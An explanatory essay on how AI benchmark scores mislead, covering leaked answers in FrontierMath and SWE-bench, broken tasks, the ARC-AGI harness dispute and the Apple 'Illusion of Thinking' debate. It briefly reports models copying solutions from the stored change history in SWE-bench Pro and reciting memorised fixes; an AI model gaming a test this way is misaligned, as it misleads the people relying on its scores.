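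All three models had evidently seen some of the tasks. Gemini, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the description and the exact change to the code, including its line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less clear, because the prompt included a hint that revealed much of the fix, but the model also added a condition about passwords that was in the real fix and not in the hint.

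A model that can recite an arbitrary detail from a text has almost certainly seen it. This doesn't show how many points the model gained from having seen the text, since it might have solved the task anyway. A failure to recite is weaker evidence still, because a model may recognise or draw on material that it can't reproduce on request.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

A private test should avoid most of these problems if the developer doesn't have a copy. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25%.

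The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people knew what that meant until January, when a contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, complaining that many contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the replies and said that OpenAI had access to much of the test but had agreed verbally not to train on it.

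Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI would get only the questions for those 50, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

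Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still run the test on many experimental models to see which changes helped. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he told critics that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch was still preparing those problems, so no outsider could have checked the 25% score when it made headlines.

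Epoch published its own result for o3, a score of about 10%, on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The result was poor evidence of a leak, although it seemed to vindicate the critics. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used a more powerful set-up or more computation, and the two had used different versions of the test, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. The model was also different. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every public version used less computation than the one it had tested, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

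OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, about 10% and about 25%. Someone at Epoch pointed this out in the comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, and added that Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. The commenter had seen the reasoning from a high-scoring run of the smaller o3-mini. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes. That looks much more like working out the answers than recalling them, since a model that had memorised them would hardly need so much computation.

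By then the 25% score had already changed some experts' minds. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the European AI Office, says its author was "really freaked out" by the score. Glazer, asked the next day, expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author later concluded that both of them had read too much into the score. Epoch published its own result 119 days after OpenAI's announcement, well over the 75 days between recent models. It spent nearly all of that time waiting for access, and published two days after OpenAI released o3 to the public.

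Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems, later provided a more direct test of the charge that OpenAI had benefited from its access. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If it had been using leaked answers, it should have done better on the 28. Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting.

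However, the model did surprisingly better on the held-out problems. If the two groups were equally hard for it, it would do this much better on the held-out problems only about 2% of the time. Those problems were probably easier, which could have hidden a small advantage on the other 28. A fairer test would compare the same two groups using a rival's model whose developer had access to neither.

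Scores on Tier 4 are now close to the maximum. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra in September 2026, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version. It also listed 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access, so that access cannot explain most of the rise from GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement first showed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then 78% within three hours, and 83% the next day. The figures are consistent with Tier 4, where the score would have fallen by four problems and then risen by two.

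Part of the rise since GPT-5.2 Pro may come from repairs to the test. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The version it released in June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed 7. At worst, a perfect mathematician would have failed all 19 and scored 62% on the old set. Scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty problems had been holding scores down during the months when critics were asking whether o3's score was too high.

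### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Programming tests went through a similar reversal, with more at stake for safety. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests hidden from the model. Some of these tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

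Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It released the best 500 on 13 August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's safety policy. If the test scores were too low, OpenAI could have missed a model reaching that level.

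By early 2026 progress seemed to have stalled, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the bug report had not mentioned. One required a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
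- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for changes the task hadn't asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, the task described one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to OpenAI's sample, which was picked from the tasks most likely to be faulty. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest fair score was about 84%, and the leading models were already within three points of it. The apparent slowdown was therefore at least partly due to this limit on scores.

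Leaks were pushing scores up instead, sometimes on the same kind of task. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the top score over the previous six months. OpenAI didn't trace all of them to leaks, but contamination could have produced a gain of that size.

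On 23 February 2026, eighteen months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### The replacement was broken too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI whose public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer leaks in it, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety adopted the test for its public dashboard partly to ground discussions of AI safety.

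The day after OpenAI's announcement, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. In the discussion, someone who had audited the whole set reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the benchmark's maintainers had not answered a complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the test after finding that some models were copying solutions from the record of past changes stored with the code. A model could cheat this way even if its training data contained none of the answers.

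OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company had audited this benchmark too after the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

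A developer has an interest in blaming a test for its model's failures, so it matters that the engineers judged more tasks broken than the review led by OpenAI's own AI did. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those may be broken too.

The effect on scores is simple to work out. Suppose that 30% of tasks are impossible to pass. A model that solves every sound task gets 100% of the remaining 70% and nothing on the rest:

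0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 0% = 70%

A perfect programmer would therefore score 70%, and anyone who took that score at face value would conclude that the programmer had failed three tasks in ten. If answers have leaked, a worse model can score higher. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks and has memorised the expected answers to half of the broken ones would get 56 points from the first group and 15 from the second, or 71% in total.

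The real top score of 80.3% was above the 70% limit, so models were passing some of the broken tasks. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tasks were counted as broken because their tests were too lax, and a half-finished fix can pass those. But the AI-led review found this to be the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Adding those tasks back raises the limit to 76.7% using the AI-led review's figure and 75.3% using the engineers', both still below the top score. The models may also have guessed some unstated requirements from the surrounding code or known them from leaked solutions, and the reviewers may have marked some fair tasks as broken. The published totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

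Neither version of SWE-bench appears in the table of coding results that OpenAI published with Astra in September. The gap between the same models varies widely among the tests that replaced them. On DeepSWE, Astra scored 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini 19.1%.

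## The ARC-AGI puzzle tests and the scores that depended on the set-up

Leaked answers should matter less on a test that requires almost no knowledge and in which every question has its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet published a set of such puzzles in 2019, and in 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize to continue the work. Leaks still occurred, but the main argument over the newest version was about how much of its earlier reasoning a model should be allowed to keep during the test.

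### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program may play superb chess and be unable to learn draughts. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize foundation built its definition of AGI on this idea. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

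A puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. In every pair, the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. This requires only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and shapes have an inside and an outside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

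ARC Prize holds that a system that fails its puzzles doesn't have AGI, because a system with AGI could learn anything people can, and ordinary people find the puzzles easy. But a system that passes may still lack other human abilities. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 "says rather little about how intelligent your system is", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted.

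Unless a test gives a system a fair chance, failing it doesn't show that the system can't learn. A student who fails because the examiner keeps taking away her notes may still be able to learn. OpenAI later made roughly this complaint about ARC-AGI-3.

### How the first two tests fell

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

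The higher score was less impressive than it looked by Chollet's own definition, because o3 reached it so inefficiently. Even the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024). If cost rose in proportion to computation, the expensive setting would have cost about $1.15 million for puzzles that take a person half a minute each. ARC Prize also had not tested a version of o3 that wasn't trained on the public puzzles, so outsiders couldn't tell how much that training had helped.

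ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It used the same kind of grids, but the rules had several steps, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. In May Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, which many people had taken for a breakthrough in reasoning, had scored 3%. The fall from 75.7% exaggerates how much harder the new puzzles were, since the public versions of o3 used less computation than the December version.

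This test remained difficult for AI systems for little more than a year. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In ARC Prize's annual competition, entrants' programs run offline and winners must publish their code. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition's top score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC Prize suspects that part of the progress came from a subtler kind of contamination. Developers couldn't train on the hidden puzzles, but they could have a model generate similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of these, a model might have been trained on something close to almost any puzzle in the test. The foundation's evidence is from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and Gemini's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta,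 although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours. Gemini's training data had evidently included ARC puzzles. As with the models that recited software fixes, this doesn't show how many points Gemini gained as a result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, goes further and describes the reasoning of leading models as still limited by their knowledge.

### Games without instructions

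ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

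ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 fully private for its competition and uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Testing sends those games to the developers' servers, so ARC Prize asks the developers to keep no data. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%.

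These percentages measure efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, divides that by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person therefore scores (1/2)², or 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

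Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions on every level:

| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | (20/20)² = 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25 | (20/25)² = 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 40 | (20/40)² = 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50 | (20/50)² = 16% | 4 | 0.64 |
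| 5 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 3.67/15, or about 24%, after completing four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A model can earn extra credit for beating people, but ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, although its formula squares the cap, which would allow 132%. A game's total also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

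The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from clumsy play and to penalise systems that try everything until something works. It thinks half marks for taking twice as long would be too generous. The formula makes low scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the results at launch. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. The launch models must usually have failed the first level or taken far longer than people did to complete it.

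### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize contrasted the models' scores of under 1% with the 100% of games that people could solve, but the two numbers measure different things. The 100% means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried it finished on their first attempt. It isn't a score under the formula, and it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game.

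ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how people did on the 25 public games. They made 342 attempts and finished 145, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the logs of these games that the average tester scored 48%.

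Part of the gap between 48% and 100% comes from people who gave up, since only those who completed a level count towards its median. The gap is also wider because the score squares the ratio of the median player's actions to each player's own. Someone who completed every level but used 44% more actions than the median player would also score 48%.

Both figures can be right. ARC Prize's figure shows that the games need no special training. Its argument about AGI requires this, because if some untrained people can do something, it is a skill that people can acquire. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how a model compares with an ordinary person. The average tester would also have fallen well short of passing by the standard that ARC Prize applies to models.

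ARC Prize has already made the human baseline easier to match. It originally compared models with the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median player after finding that luck could decide who came second. The switch and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the choice of human baseline had little to do with the models' low scores at launch.

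### What the harness threw away

Later that spring ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes models that recognized what a key did but never developed this into a theory of the game. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes won a level without learning why. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, including correct ones, but didn't stick to them. In one game it recognized that objects moved as mirror images, but then kept considering whether the game was Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

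OpenAI's staff watched GPT-5.6 Sol play and also thought it "didn't appear too bright", but on 29 July they published a different explanation. OpenAI's models reason privately before each move, and ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens.

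OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one move to the next, and compaction has the model summarise old material before its context window fills up. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's list had got past the first.

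This suggests that GPT-5.5 may have kept reconsidering which game it was playing partly because it couldn't remember having already decided. OpenAI didn't report rerunning GPT-5.5, so this remains a guess. Forgetting also can't explain everything, because Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's official list, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% there five days before OpenAI's post.

OpenAI argued that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that deletes that reasoning measures a product hardly anyone uses. The comparison with people supports this argument, since human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

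According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it keeps comparisons fair by using one standard set-up without any company's special settings. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude. The foundation had been wary of harnesses from the start. Before launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scores largely measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness.

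That is a good argument against harnesses made for the benchmark, but retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any customer can switch on. Chollet accepted the distinction. He would forbid harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permit general settings open to all users, according to Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026). The foundation had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the developers' models, as happened with written-out reasoning. A better objection to OpenAI's settings is that outsiders can't see what the model has kept, and that companies differ in what their models keep.

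### Two scores for Astra

ARC Prize ended the procedural part of the dispute on 3 September, 36 days after OpenAI's post, by testing GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its results, published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. The foundation now reports both kinds of score and labels them. It thinks the standard score shows how models compare through the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

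Astra's reasoning setting mattered much less with the adapter. On the standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum, but with the adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. On the standard harness it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at "low", perhaps because it then did more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which that harness keeps. Astra's best run also cost less with the adapter, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 on the standard harness.

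ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each test once, so the figures don't show how much luck affects a score. All twelve Astra runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit in that policy.

Many reports soon made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, and Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this. Noqta had made a similar mistake in July, when it compared Sol's scores of 7.8% on the semi-private games and 38.3% on the public ones and described a fivefold improvement, although the improvement on the same games was threefold.

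A fair comparison with Astra also requires Sol's score with the adapter, which OpenAI estimated at about 30%, according to a Hacker News comment by intenex. ARC Prize scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard harness in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, posted the same month, gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

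| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize doesn't label the harness for the 97.7% on its results page, but a score so far above 79% presumably came from the adapter. If so, Anthropic's model leads by almost 9 points on one harness and OpenAI's by about 2 on the other, so which company is ahead depends on the harness. The jump from Sol to Astra was large on both harnesses, about 55 points on one and 70 on the other, in less than two months.

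Systems built for the competition show that a good memory can help a much weaker model score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tried moves in short batches and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to a combination of many design and training choices. ARC Prize keeps specialised systems like this off its official list. The score is poor evidence of general intelligence, but it shows that playing these games well no longer requires one of the leading models.

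Outsiders also can't rule out that developers trained on imitations of the games, as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. The foundation watches for this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but it has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In the April paper, it called the private games much harder for both people and AI, and Sol did score lower on the semi-private ones. In its current policy, it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Until the foundation settles which set is harder, the comparison can't reveal much about whether developers trained on imitations.

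### Why the test's makers would not call it AGI

Astra's result led Chollet to bring forward his forecast for AGI. He said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, as Pixel Magazine reported in *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) two days after the release. His foundation had expected that even when AI could finish the games, it would need many more actions than people. But with the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

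Astra's notes also impressed the testers. It invented a shorthand for each game, writing "retract10 to2" for one step in a plan, and kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

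OpenAI's president had just called Astra AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. The foundation pointed out that the real world is more complex and open-ended than its games, which have fixed rules and definite endings. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The foundation did not give the lower score as its reason, even though Astra had failed to reach the human standard on the harness that ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to handle.

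### A remaining gap or a moved goalpost

The day after ARC-AGI-3 came out, people on a forum thread called *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* argued about what would happen when AI passed it. One predicted that Chollet would say the companies had gamed the test, then release ARC-AGI-4, and feared that this could go on for 25 years. Another replied that Chollet had never claimed otherwise, and that the idea was to keep making tests until someone found the best one.

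The critics can point to how ARC Prize presented the test. Semafor reported at the launch that the foundation said it would warn when true AGI arrived. The foundation released its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The paper defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on average across the private games. Less than six months after launch, Astra did that on the semi-private games, at least with the adapter, and the foundation started thinking about the next test. If the foundation treats only failures as evidence about AGI, no result can lead it to say that AGI has arrived.

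ARC Prize can answer that it announced this rule in advance. It says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the April paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". The foundation also previewed ARC-AGI-3 publicly in July and August 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far beyond the best systems, so it didn't invent the new test to explain away success on the old one. The newer test also measures something the older one missed. In November 2026 a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

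On balance the measurements look honest, and the critics are mostly right about the publicity. Each version identified something that most people could learn and the AI of the day could not, although the harness made the gap on ARC-AGI-3 look larger than it was. ARC Prize has no rule for when to stop. Its definition suggests that AGI has arrived when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than AI does. But that depends on how hard people look, and a government that waited for them to give up could still be waiting years after AI had gained the abilities the government cared about.

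The choice of the next test may strengthen the critics' case. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Both matter for safety, but members of the public can't demonstrate either in a 90-minute session. A system's failure on the earlier tests was significant because ordinary people could pass them, whereas very few people can improve AI research.

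## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over a negative result

Experts dispute low scores much as they dispute high ones. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models failed completely on puzzles that a few lines of code can solve. Critics blamed the test within days, and OpenAI did the same the following year when its model scored badly on ARC-AGI-3.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether writing out a long train of thought before answering, as reasoning models do, helps them solve problems in general or mainly familiar ones. Mathematics benchmarks couldn't settle this because the models may have already seen the answers. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. The researchers therefore used puzzles, which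 they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the other n − 1 have to go back on top of it. The number of moves for n disks is therefore twice the number for n − 1, plus one, or 2^n − 1 in total. The method is the same for any number of disks, but ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

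In Checker Jumping, two colours of checkers swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

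On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero. The fall was steep. With reasoning on, Claude almost always solved Hanoi with five disks. Its accuracy was below 80% with seven, and it solved hardly any with eight, by Gary Marcus's reading of the graphs in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

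Two other findings made the result look worse. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, mostly with plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included a method for solving Hanoi that they only had to follow. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs", and more than 150,000 people read his post.

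### Checking the replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is dated 10 June. Alex Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called the paper a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen on discovering that researchers in the field regularly have to review conference submissions of about the same quality.

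In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dwelt on the joke, but anyone can check the reply's main claims regardless of why they were made, and one was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents if the boat holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and marked the models wrong on them. They dropped these cases from a later revision, explaining that six or more pairs need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle. They did not say that the earlier cases had been impossible, but they did point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the collapse came before the impossible cases.

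Lawsen's objection about the length of the answers was much weaker. At an estimated ten tokens per move, a complete Hanoi solution needs this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Share of the 64,000 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model had enough output space to list the moves for 15 disks. The Apple team removed everything above 12 disks in its revision, and Marcus granted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the team should have addressed the problem. But the models failed at eight disks, where the answer needs only 4% of that space. Lawsen had first put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that a model writes out the complete list again at every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In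 the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that the models collapse well before it.

Lawsen then suggested that models choose to stop early, citing a transcript in which a model wrote that it would break off to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures and some of the drop in reasoning, but it doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

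Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This doesn't contradict Apple's result, because the Apple team had given the models the method as a program and they still made mistakes carrying it out themselves. The models could evidently write the procedure but not follow it reliably for hundreds of steps.

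A smaller objection concerned Blocks World. Lawsen quoted Apple's prompt as requiring the minimum sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than any sequence that works. The prompt printed in the revision requires only "the sequence of moves", although the main text still gives the aim as the minimum number of moves. The revision's list of replies to critics doesn't mention the difference.

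### Why eight disks were too many

About a month after Apple's paper, the Spanish team of Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested whether long answers had caused the failures Apple reported. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and mostly looping through legal moves. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens for a solution, and no model reached that limit.

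The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The solution still takes 197 crossings, so length alone did not make the model fail. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. The early failure that Apple relied on therefore seems to have been a weakness of the models it tested, not of reasoning models in general.

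One explanation for the failures on Hanoi is that small errors add up under exact-match scoring. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of a perfect list for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. But independent errors can't fully explain Apple's curve. Eight disks take twice as many moves as seven, plus one, so a model that solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of eight-disk ones, but Claude solved hardly any of them.

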